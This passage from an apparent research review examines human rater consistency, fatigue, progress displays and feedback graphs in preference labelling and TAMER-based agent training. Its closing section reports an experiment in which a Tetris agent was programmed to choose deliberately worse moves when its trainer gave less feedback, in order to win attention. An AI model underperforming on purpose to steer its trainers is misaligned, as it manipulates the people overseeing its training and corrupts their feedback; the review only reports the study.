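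The order of the pairs may have made the consistency test easier. Both versions picked each repeated pair from those the person had already labelled, so early pairs had more chances to come up again. If each labelled pair was equally likely to be picked, about 3.5 of the ten repeats would have come from the first 15 pairs. FARPLS was designed to start with pairs whose two items differed clearly, which are probably easier to judge the same way twice.

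The messages may have encouraged people to concentrate, but participants rated them as less helpful than the other features. They gave the ordering 6.24 out of 7 for helping them get used to the task and form criteria, and the messages 5.05 for helping with boredom. These ratings measure different benefits, so they do not show which feature improved consistency most.

To isolate the effect of a progress display, researchers would have to show everyone the same plain videos in the same order. They could vary only whether people saw the ten steps and whether they received messages about consistency, creating four groups. The groups without consistency messages would see a neutral note at the same points, so everyone had the same number of pauses. Some pairs of videos would need a known correct answer. Participants would also need to be free to leave early, because progress displays are usually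 meant to keep people from quitting.

This experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose the ten steps raised consistency by 5 percentage points, half the difference between the groups in the FARPLS study. If people varied as much as they did in that study, researchers would need about 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Telling raters how well they are doing

A rater's answer to a single repeated pair is a poor basis for telling them they seem tired. Even if their attention never changed, a rater who answers repeated pairs the same way 80% of the time would get about two reminders in ten checks, and would have an 89% chance of getting at least one.

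Many of these reminders would follow close pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" answer. A rater may be paying full attention and still change their mind about two nearly identical videos.

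*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that companies could link raters' contracts to how often they give the same answer when a question is repeated. This avoids the cost of expert checks and doesn't penalise raters with unusual tastes for disagreeing with others. But the scheme assumes that a committed rater will rarely change an answer. It would also give people a reason to memorise their choices or follow a simple rule, such as always preferring the faster robot.

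FARPLS has only two messages, one for a matching answer and one for a changed answer, but when Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in existing data on harmful content, they found a continuous range among raters, with no separate group of bad ones. A developer who wants to report consistency could at least wait for several repeats and leave out close pairs.

The evidence is better on telling raters how accurate they are, which requires items with known answers. In *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments* (Jin, Carman and Xie, 2016), paid crowdworkers judged whether web documents were highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to a search. Experts had already judged the same documents. Workers who saw their own accuracy and the group's average were right 43.2% of the time, compared with 45.4% for those who saw neither. Workers who saw a leaderboard ranked by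 accuracy were right 47.9% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers later offered a $1 bonus to the ten best workers and removed people who did badly on test questions. In the largest version of this experiment, with 197 workers, those who saw a leaderboard were right 52.9% of the time and the others 51.2% (p = 0.039). Both groups could win the bonus and received some information about their accuracy on the test questions, so the leaderboard itself added about 1.7 percentage points.

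Feedback produced a larger improvement in a task where people drew boxes around every face in a photo. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, found that accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, up to 14 in one image. They tried paying more for photos with more faces, offering bonuses, splitting up the work, and having workers improve each other's answers. None of these raised quality, but regularly giving workers feedback on photos with known answers did.

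The best version tested workers at the start and throughout the job, and gave warnings and bonuses based on their results. It improved accuracy by 7.5% over the version without feedback, and by 5.7% over a basic version with feedback. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the timing of the tests and the warnings and bonuses, not from the feedback alone.

Feedback on known answers is more likely to improve judgements than the reminder in FARPLS. A worker who learns that they missed a face in the corner knows what to do differently next time, but the FARPLS reminder doesn't show which pair the rater answered differently or which of the two answers was better. Feedback on known answers only makes sense when there is a correct answer, because on a question of taste it would teach raters to copy whoever wrote the answer key.

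### Progress bars in web surveys

The best direct evidence on showing people how much of a job remains comes from online surveys. *Where Am I?* (Villar, Callegaro and Yang, 2013) combined 32 experiments that randomly assigned people to see a progress bar or not. The experiments came from ten articles dated 2001 to 2011, and the surveys typically took about 20 minutes.

The bars moved in three ways. Constant bars showed the share of pages or questions completed. Fast-to-slow bars moved quickly at first and slowed down later, while slow-to-fast bars did the opposite. The table's second column illustrates the difference with invented readings. The last column converts the combined results into the share of people who would quit a survey with each type of bar if 20% would quit without one.

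| Type of bar | Possible reading a quarter of the way through | Experiments | Share who quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 18 | 21% |
| Fast-to-slow | 50% | 6 of 7 | 17% |
| Slow-to-fast | 10% | 7 | 28% |

(These figures treat the results as odds ratios, as the paper describes them. The formula printed in the paper actually gives a ratio of drop-out rates, which would raise the last figure to about 31%.)

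The result for constant bars could easily be chance (p = 0.37), so there is no sign that the most common kind of bar keeps people from quitting. The harm from slow-to-fast bars is much clearer (p = 0.001).

The benefit of fast-to-slow bars is less certain. It was significant only after Villar and colleagues excluded one of the seven experiments, a 20-minute survey in *Effects of Different Types of Progress Indicators on Drop-Out Rates* (Matzat, Snijders and van der Horst, 2009), because its result was out of line with the others. The 17% in the table comes from the remaining six. An effect that depends on excluding an unusual result from so few experiments is a weak basis for recommending these bars. They can also be deceptive, and Villar and colleagues advise against deliberately misrepresenting people's progress.

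Villar and colleagues suggest that people keep weighing the effort still needed against what they will get for finishing. A progress bar helps them estimate that effort, so it can discourage them as well as encourage them. *The impact of progress indicators on task completion* (2010), one of the experiments they included, found that more people quit when the bar moved slowly at the start.

Among surveys that offered a small reward for finishing, which seem especially relevant to paid work, constant bars raised the odds of quitting by 17% (p = 0.025), but again only after the researchers left out unusual results. With all the surveys included, the p-value was 0.16.

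The two excluded results came from *Should I Stay or Should I go* (2011), an experiment that deliberately gave some people misleading estimates of the survey's length. One group expected five minutes and needed about 20, while the other expected 40 and needed about 27. Villar and colleagues kept another group that expected ten minutes and also needed about 27, so the misleading estimates don't justify excluding only these two. The evidence that bars put off people who are working for a reward is therefore weak.

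People seem to like progress bars. When members of one survey panel were asked whether they would recommend using them, the average answer was 4.2 out of 5. But in another study, where people had to click a link to see their progress, only a third did, and on average they clicked just once.

A later study also gives little reason to expect a benefit. Liu and Wronski (2018), in *Examining Completion Rates in Web Surveys via Over 25,000 Real-World Surveys*, found that people were more likely to finish surveys without a progress bar. The study was observational, so the bars may not have caused the difference. Survey designers might, for example, add bars more often to long surveys, which people are less likely to finish anyway.

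### Progress bars in paid labelling

The survey experiments measured whether people finished, but a developer who collects ratings also needs to know whether the answers are good. Villar and colleagues found no research on how progress bars affect the quality of answers. They point out that a bar might persuade unmotivated people to stay, and that these people might give worse answers. A careless rater who finishes could be worse for a developer than one who leaves early.

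Pay also affects whether raters quit. In the surveys, only people who finished received a reward, usually points or entry into a prize draw. Raters paid only for a complete batch are in a similar position, so a slow start might lead them to leave before they have spent much time. Raters paid for each item can stop at any point and keep what they have earned, so they have less reason to care how much remains.

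The lesson about speed probably carries over, because a labelling job can easily produce a misleading bar by accident. Suppose a batch contains 80 short chats that take 20 seconds each and 20 long documents that take four minutes each. If the chats come first, a bar that counts items will reach 80% when only a quarter of the working time has passed. If the documents come first, it will show 20% when three-quarters of the time has passed, and raters may quit because the job looks much longer than it is. A bar based on expected working time would avoid both problems.

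The ten steps in the FARPLS study had a slow start of this kind. The first step had 16 comparisons, including the repeated pair, while the others had 11 each. People also took longer over each pair at the beginning, while they were learning the task. The display therefore moved most slowly when people were finding out how tedious the work was. Putting fewer pairs in the first step would have made the steps more equal in time and the display more accurate and encouraging.

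## Fatigue in long labelling jobs

Suggesting that raters take a break makes sense only if their judgement gets worse as a job goes on. A half-hour experiment like the one with FARPLS can hardly show this. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed a job that lasted about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana (a language of South Africa and Botswana), labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500, each in their own time. The tweets were written by people rather than an AI system, but the students followed much the same routine of reading a short text, clicking an answer and moving on.

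Agreement between the students fell steeply, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa treats every label as equally likely by chance. With five possible labels, these scores mean that two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% of the time at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

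Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which is hard to decide when people criticise indirectly or ironically. Abdulmumin and colleagues concluded that the students had become less engaged, not that the tweets had become harder. They noted that agreement was about the same for long and short tweets, and for tweets that software found easy or hard to identify as Setswana. But a short tweet in clear Setswana can still be ironic, so the later batches may have contained more tweets that were hard to label.

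### Runs of identical labels

The researchers also looked for what they call autopilot, where someone keeps giving the same label without thinking about each tweet. They measured run length, the number of times in a row that a person gives the same label. Suppose a student's labels are neutral, neutral, negative, neutral, negative, negative, negative, positive. These eight labels form five runs, with lengths of 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1, so the average run length is 1.6.

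The students' runs of identical labels averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and about 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs lengthened consistently for students B and C, but the trend was weaker for student A. Streaks of five or more identical labels also became more common, mostly in B's and C's work from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement fell most.

Runs can lengthen without anyone being tired. If a person judges every tweet on its merits and the tweets come in random order, the chance that the next label matches the last one is the sum of the squared label shares. The expected run length is therefore about:

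1 / (1 − sum of squared label shares)

With three equally common labels, the squared shares of the labels sum to 1/3, and the expected run of identical labels is 1.5 tweets. If 60% of the tweets are neutral, 20% negative and 20% positive, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.44, and the expected run is about 1.8 tweets. The same reasoning gives the number of long streaks to expect from an attentive person.

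| Neutral, negative and positive tweets | Expected run length | Expected streaks of five or more in 500 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 43%, 42%, 15% (the whole project) | 1.6 | 8 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.8 | 16 |
| 62%, 28%, 10% | 1.9 | 18 |

If every batch had matched the project's overall mix, an attentive student's average run of identical labels would have been between about 1.5 and 1.75 in 95% of batches. An average of 1.9 is too high to be chance, but a batch with 62% neutral tweets would explain it. Abdulmumin and colleagues don't report the label shares in each batch or say that they assigned tweets to batches at random, so the mix may have changed. They call runs of five or more a conservative sign of careless labelling, but an attentive student would produce several in every batch.

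The difference between the students is better evidence. All three labelled the same tweets, so a change in the tweets should have lengthened everyone's runs by a similar amount. B and C probably started judging tweets differently. They may have stopped paying attention or decided to count doubtful tweets as neutral. Counting doubtful tweets as neutral would lengthen their runs and increase their disagreements with A even if they read every tweet carefully.

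A fairer test would shuffle each student's labels within a batch, keeping the share of each label the same. If the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones, and the other students had no such runs on the same tweets, autopilot would be a more convincing explanation. The researchers instead suggest an alert when the average run passes a threshold such as 1.8, to prompt a discussion or a rest break. With 60% neutral tweets, it would go off about half the time for attentive raters, and it would miss a tired rater who clicked at random.

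They also recommend having people relabel a few training items at the start of each batch, which is a better check because the items stay the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did something similar with two annotators who marked which contrasting phrases in research papers they found annoying. The items came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator found 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but the overall rate was flat within each batch. That looks more like a change of standard between days than fatigue, which should have built up during each batch.

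### Speed, deadlines and working together

The Setswana students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. The largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, which suggests practice rather than carelessness. People usually get faster as they learn a task. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time per tweet dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets.

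At around ten seconds per tweet, the project needed only about ten hours of labelling from each student between 14 March and 24 May. This probably didn't exhaust anyone. The students may have become bored, or had more pressing things to do. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the fifth batch coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and that the seventh ran almost to the end of the semester. A student who rushes through tweets the night before a test isn't fatigued by the labelling, and a shorter session might not help.

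The strongest pattern in the data was that the students agreed less when they labelled the same tweet further apart in time. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, 0.80 for those labelled between a minute and a day apart, and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. The researchers therefore recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets in a shared online session.

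But timing was closely tied to the stage of the project. The average gap between the first and last student to label a tweet was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that changed over those weeks could also have lowered agreement. The researchers don't compare tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch, which would have helped separate the effect of timing from those other changes.

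Three people labelled the same tweet within a minute on 901 occasions, so they must have gone through parts of the list almost in step. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but the paper doesn't report whether they talked. If they did, the near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.98) would partly reflect shared decisions, just as showing everyone the same suggested answer can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. There were no correct answers to check the labels against.

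### Why long-term crowdworkers looked stable

A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in accuracy. It analysed about nine million image descriptions, questions and checks from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours, and compared their accuracy at the beginning and end of their time on the job.

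| Task | People with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The researchers used other workers' majority verdict as the correct answer, and it matched the researchers' own verdict in 98.2% of 1,000 cases. People who checked answers also got about 25% faster, with no loss of accuracy.

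Selection could explain part of the contrast with the Setswana project. The table includes only a quarter of the people who described images and about one in twenty of those who did the other tasks, so someone who got bored and left after 30 tasks isn't in it. Those who stayed could also stop whenever they wanted, so they may have done little work while tired. The students had a fixed set of tweets to finish.

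Hata and colleagues also randomly assigned workers to a strict standard, which required 96% accuracy on test questions, or a lenient one, which required 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 96% in every group, so people apparently did not adjust their effort to the standard. But of the 267 people who faced the strict standard and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once it fell below 96%. A developer who looked only at the remaining workers would see consistently good work and might conclude that the job suited everyone.

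The long-term averages could also hide fatigue within a single day. If people became less accurate every evening and recovered overnight, their first and last months could look identical. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) examined accuracy within sessions as people tried to spot fake profiles on social networks. Both groups got faster as they judged more profiles, but crowdworkers' accuracy tended to fall while experts' accuracy stayed steady.

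Satisficing is another possible explanation, because people can put in less effort and still give correct answers. For example, "A man is standing" is true of many photos. Hata and colleagues measured how varied people's wording was as the share of two-word sequences that appeared only once across two consecutive tasks. In image descriptions, this share fell slightly, from 82.4% to 78.4%, but some people came to write nearly the same sentences for every image. The researchers classed about 7% of those describing images and 2% of those writing questions as satisficers. These percentages depend on the cutoff they chose, but accuracy alone would not have identified these people. A rater comparing chatbot replies could similarly satisfice by always picking the longer one, and would often agree with careful raters.

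Practice can also offset fatigue. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts after a long project. They became much faster, and agreement stayed about the same (0.319 before and 0.327 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect). Experts' agreement rose slightly, but other people's did not. If practice improves judgement while fatigue weakens it, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

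### Breaks and diversions

Crowdwork experiments suggest that short breaks can keep people working for longer, but not that they improve the work. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave people at least an hour's worth of tasks and interrupted some of them with a comic or a game. In the game, people could bet part of their earnings at fair odds. There were three kinds of task, and each combination of task and break had 30 people. The researchers' statistical results imply roughly the following averages, assuming that they modelled the number of tasks each person completed:

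| Task | No break | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Deciding whether to merge database entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying the subject of an image | 48 | 22 | 71 |

The comic and the game both clearly increased the number of article ratings. The comic also helped with database entries (p = 0.006), while the game had no significant effect on them. In the image task, the game made people leave sooner (p = 0.042), while the comic's estimated effect was positive but could easily be due to chance. The researchers' statement that breaks seemed to drive people away from the image task is therefore true only of the game.

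A break may work better when the task is demanding and the break resembles it. A quick image task may leave people with little to recover from, so a game only interrupts their work. When a game is played for money, people may also stay on the job because they hope to win, whether or not they feel rested.

Speed and accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Breaks, like progress bars, can keep people working longer without necessarily improving their answers.

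Several of the same researchers later tested occasional games and cartoons on more types of task, in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). According to the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), people stayed longer and responded faster, and quality held steady. Letting people choose when to pause may also work. In *Running Out of Time* (Yin, Suri and Gray, 2018), crowdworkers who were given more control over their time within a task did more work of similar quality. A second experiment found that people would give up significant pay for this control.

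Some studies now require raters to rest. For example, *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) made people take a timed break halfway through a long rating session. This seems a reasonable precaution, but the researchers report no comparison with people who worked straight through.

A developer could also give each item to whoever is least tired. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested software that chose annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and found that this led to fewer mistakes than using accuracy alone. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows that such software can avoid tired annotators when it knows how tired they are. It doesn't show how much fatigue harms real people's work, or whether a developer could measure fatigue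 well enough to use it.

### Comparing answers from language models

There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who compare language-model answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of answers from 1 to 100, either as text or as speech. Each person judged up to 20 pairs, which took about 26 minutes for text and 45 minutes for speech. The average rating did not change over the session, but people sped up by an estimated 40% or so for text and 25% for speech between the first pair and the last.

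The researchers take this as a sign of greater efficiency, not less effort. They may be right, but a steady average rating is weak evidence for it, because someone who began choosing ratings at random could keep the same average. About nine people rated each answer, so checking whether people's later ratings agreed less with everyone else's would have been more informative. The only attention check came at the beginning, before anyone had time to get tired.

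*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) covers a longer job, in which people compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each. The fastest person typically took under two minutes per pair and the slowest took seven, so the whole job would have taken roughly two to seven hours. Nobody seemed to start rushing, but a person can spend five minutes on a pair and read very little of it.

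*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) claims to have reduced fatigue by replacing ordinary two-way choices with separate sliders for how much annotators support and oppose each answer. Quality reportedly fell by 0.03 per hour with the sliders and 0.08 with two-way choices. But each group had only five annotators, so one unusually persistent person could have produced much of the difference. Du reports no significance test for the difference and doesn't explain how quality was measured, so this is very weak evidence for using sliders.

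A changed answer isn't enough to show fatigue. The people who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their minds, with no suggestion that they were tired. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes someone who gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same useless reply, which only repeated the user's message. The score of 47 suggests careless reading, but people can read carelessly at any point in a session.

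If fatigue affects preferences, the kind of mistake it causes matters more than how many it causes. Suppose tired raters give 20% of all judgements. If they choose at random, an answer that rested raters prefer 73% of the time will be chosen about 68% of the time overall. The reward model will underestimate the gap between the answers but still score the preferred one higher. If tired raters instead become 15 percentage points more likely to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the longer one will be chosen 53% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to these choices will score it about 0.12 higher, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions will not remove the error.

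The second calculation uses illustrative figures from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which is mainly about distress. The paper suggests that raters under sustained strain might come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation, but this is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data showing that it happens. To test it, the paper proposes looking for preferences that drift within a session after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

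Developers would need better records to run such a test. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include the time of each rating, but usually not breaks, workload or how long someone had been working. The time spent on each rating is not a good substitute. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that it only weakly indicated how strongly people preferred one response over another, even when each person's times were compared only with their own. A developer who records when each session starts and stops, shows items in random order, and repeats a few with clear answers could at least see whether the same person does worse in the third hour than in the first.

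## Showing trainers how well the agent is learning

People who train an agent while watching it also tend to press the feedback buttons often at first and only occasionally later. They may be tired, think the agent plays well enough, or doubt that another press will change anything. Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tried to keep people involved by putting a graph above the game. One version showed how well the agent was playing and another showed how uncertain it was, so both tracked the agent's learning rather than the person's progress through a job. The experiment dates from 2013 or earlier, and its agent was far simpler than current AI systems.

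### How TAMER learns from button presses

The agent used TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone first proposed in 2008 and described further in 2009. TAMER learns to predict how the trainer will rate each possible action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Lambert counts it among the first methods resembling modern RLHF, because it also fits a reward model to human judgements.

The task was Tetris, in which pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board ten columns wide and each completed row disappears. The game ends when the stack grows too high. The agent chose a final position for each piece, and ordinary software moved the piece there. The trainer pressed one key to reward the placement or another to punish it. Each press counted as +1 or −1, and the trainer could press repeatedly for emphasis.

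TAMER describes the effect of each placement with 46 numbers, called features, such as the change in the number of holes. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict the trainer's feedback. After each response, it adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (actual feedback − predicted feedback) × feature

Suppose the weight on holes is −0.2 and a placement creates one hole and changes nothing else, so TAMER predicts feedback of −0.2. If the trainer presses the punishment key once, the feedback is −1, and the prediction was too high by 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.08 to −0.28, and the agent becomes less likely to leave holes.

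The agent looks only at the feedback it expects for the current placement and doesn't plan ahead. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer already thinks ahead, since people dislike a hole because of the trouble it will cause later. This makes learning fast but also makes the agent depend heavily on the trainer's judgement.

Trainers' standards can shift during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research from 2017 in which trainers judged actions against the agent's current ability. A trainer might praise a tidy placement in the first game but not in the tenth. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) allows for this by turning people's scores into comparisons between moments close together, when their standards have had little time to change.

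### The performance and uncertainty graphs

Li and colleagues compared three versions of the Tetris screen. The plain version had no graph. The performance version showed one bar for each game, whose height showed the number of lines cleared. The uncertainty version showed one bar for each piece, on a scale marked only "high" and "low".

The researchers calculated uncertainty from how much the current situation resembled earlier ones that had received feedback:

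uncertainty = 0.55 × d1 + 0.30 × d2 + 0.15 × d3

Here d1, d2 and d3 are the distances to the three most similar situations with feedback, starting with the nearest. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between features.

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9, or 3.2. Once the trainer presses a key, the current situation has feedback, so the distances become 0, 2 and 4 and uncertainty drops to 1.2. It drops by the same amount whether the trainer rewarded a good placement, punished it by mistake or pressed a key at random. Three identical situations with contradictory feedback would bring the bar to zero, although they would give the agent little information about what the trainer wanted.

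The researchers knew this was a crude measure. They chose it because they expected it to draw out as much feedback as possible, and TAMER didn't use it for learning.

### What the 51 trainers did

Li and colleagues recruited 70 people online and analysed 51 of them. The others either never started or used the wrong ID when they came back, and so trained more than one agent. Of the 51, 16 had no graph, 16 had the performance graph and 19 had the uncertainty graph. They could train their agents as often as they liked for a week.

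The table gives each group's average increase over the group with no graph. The percentages come from the first report, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), by Li, Hung and colleagues.

| Measure | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
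| Button presses | +165% (p = 0.034) | +390% (p = 0.016) |

A 220% increase means 3.2 times as much training time. The later journal article gives the increase as "2.2 times more", which is easy to misread as 2.2 times as much.

These p-values come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to about 0.10 for the uncertainty graph's effect on training time and about 0.07 for the performance graph's effect on button presses. The evidence that the graphs kept people involved is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

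The two graphs seem to have encouraged different behaviour. Judging by the average number of presses divided by the average number of pieces, people with the performance graph pressed about 60% less per piece than those with no graph, while people with the uncertainty graph pressed about 30% more. Pieces also fell about twice as fast in the performance group, where people could set the speed themselves. Some of the extra "training" may therefore have been people watching to see how high the next bar would go, which could take a long time because a game with 1,000 cleared lines takes about 2,500 pieces.

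### Whether the agents played better

To measure what each agent had learned, the researchers stopped its learning and had it play 20 games. On average, agents trained with no graph cleared 926.5 lines per game, those trained with the performance graph cleared 1,241.8, and those trained with the uncertainty graph cleared 645.1.

Neither difference from the group with no graph was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Both tests were one-sided. The researchers had predicted that both graphs would raise scores, but the p-value for the uncertainty graph must refer to a decline. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.5, meaning that if a graph had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about half of such experiments.

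Based on the p-values, the true effect of the performance graph could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 700 lines to a gain of about 1,300. For the uncertainty graph, it could be anything from a loss of about 1,100 to a gain of about 500. An experiment would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one seen with the performance graph.

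The ranges are wide because agents differ greatly in performance. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), which also used TAMER and Tetris, found that after about 720 pieces, 23 of 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. A group's average can easily change depending on how many failed agents it happens to contain.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the differences aren't significant, but point out that the performance group was consistently ahead during training and the uncertainty group behind. This consistency adds little evidence, because every point on a group's curve comes from the same people. A group that happened to include several good trainers would probably stay ahead throughout.

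Longer training would probably bring little benefit, because nearly all the improvement came in the first 600 pieces of feedback and scores then levelled off. The graphs mainly kept people training after that point, when more feedback of the same kind made little difference.

### The claim that "you get what you measure"

Li and colleagues conclude that their results fit the management saying "you get what you measure". They say that trainers who saw the agent's performance worked to improve it, while trainers who saw the agent's uncertainty worked to reduce it and neglected the game.

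The claim about uncertainty is plausible. People who saw the agent's uncertainty pressed the buttons nearly five times as much as those with no graph, and uncertainty fell. But any press lowers uncertainty, so it could have fallen even if nobody was trying to lower it. The claim that measuring performance raised performance rests on the difference of 315 lines, which is too uncertain to support it.

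The researchers looked for further evidence in the boards that received feedback. After the first 300 pieces or so, people with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many where the stack was highest in the middle. One would expect this if they were trying to lower the bars, because an unusual board is far from any that has received feedback. Its bar is therefore tall, and a single press lowers it a long way.

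However, the direction of cause and effect is unclear. The trainers in this group who gave more focused feedback had better agents, but a good agent also keeps its stack tidy, which gives its trainer fewer unusual boards to judge.

Li and colleagues also simulated a distracted trainer. They took the recorded feedback from the group with no graph, added random rewards or punishments to some of the placements that people had ignored, and trained new agents on the altered feedback. When each ignored placement had a 25% chance of receiving random feedback, the new agents had about the same final score and average uncertainty as those in the real uncertainty group.

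This shows that random presses could have caused the lower score, but not that people made them. The researchers tried several probabilities and picked the one that fitted best, and the lower score may itself have been due to chance. The fit also worsened over time. After the first 400 pieces, a probability of 50% matched the uncertainty data better, which the researchers take as a sign that people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

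A more direct test would check which placements people rewarded and punished. If people with the uncertainty graph were pressing at random, they should have rewarded more placements that left holes than other trainers did, and punished more that cleared lines. The recorded data would have allowed this comparison.

Personality may also have mattered. Thirty-eight people filled in a questionnaire, and among those with the uncertainty graph, more empathetic people trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They might have felt sorry for an agent that seemed unsure and pressed a button to help it. But this result comes from about 13 people and was one of 24 correlations, so it is best treated as an idea for another study.

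### Leaderboards for trainers

The same team next added competition. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) had 85 people train Tetris agents through Facebook. One group saw no graph, and another saw the performance graph. A third saw the graph and a leaderboard of their friends and other users, and a fourth saw both and received Facebook notifications about their position.

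People with leaderboards trained for longer, and their agents reached higher average scores. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so the increase probably came from a few very keen people. The notifications didn't improve the agents any further. This experiment could have been a second test of the performance graph against no graph, but the two-page report discusses only the effects of the leaderboards.

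A much larger study took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Families and groups of friends trained their own agents in the same room for up to 15 minutes. Everyone saw a performance graph, so the study can't show whether the graph helped. The researchers varied whether people also saw a leaderboard of their own group, and whether they believed that the agent was learning from their facial expressions as well as their key presses. (In fact, it learned only from the key presses.)

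*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that the leaderboard slightly increased feedback among people told to use only the keys (p = 0.05), with an effect size of 0.10 out of a maximum of 1. The increase among people told to use their faces too was not significant (p = 0.15). The agents' final scores were a little higher with a leaderboard, but not significantly (p = 0.30 and p = 0.21). The paper nevertheless says that the results "show" that competition can motivate people to train better agents.

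In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues later analysed 498 of the visitors and made the stronger claim that competition significantly improved learning, especially for the best trainers. They first sorted the agents by the game level each one usually reached, but that level is itself a result of training. If competition helped some mediocre trainers get their agents to the top level, for example, the top groups with and without a leaderboard would contain different kinds of trainers, and comparing them could be misleading.

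Two other observations from the museum are reasons not to rely on a performance graph. Feedback rose briefly and then fell sharply in all four groups, even though everyone could see the agent's score. After a while, trainers also began teaching Mario things like picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. To do this, they had to discourage him from running to the right, which was how he finished levels and earned 100 points for each, so scores fell. The trainers were looking at a graph of the score when they chose to teach something else, perhaps because they found it more fun. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that "you get what you measure".

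The researchers hoped to eventually use facial expressions as feedback once people stopped pressing keys. Software analyzing two seconds of video around each key press distinguished rewards from punishments 66% of the time for people who had neither a leaderboard nor instructions to use their faces, and 78% of the time for people who had both. But all the clips were recorded around key presses, and people who have stopped pressing keys may also have stopped reacting.

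### An agent that played worse when ignored

An agent can use its own behaviour, rather than a graph, to get more attention from its trainer. Knox and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a Tetris agent that was programmed to choose worse placements when its trainer gave less feedback. They compared it with an ordinary TAMER agent, which always chose the placement it rated highest.

The agent tracked how often the trainer had responded recently, giving much more weight to the latest pieces. If the trainer had responded to every piece so far, this measure would be 1. It would fall to 0.2 after one ignored piece and to 0.04 after two. As it fell, the agent became more likely to choose its second-best option, a mediocre option, or even the worst one available.

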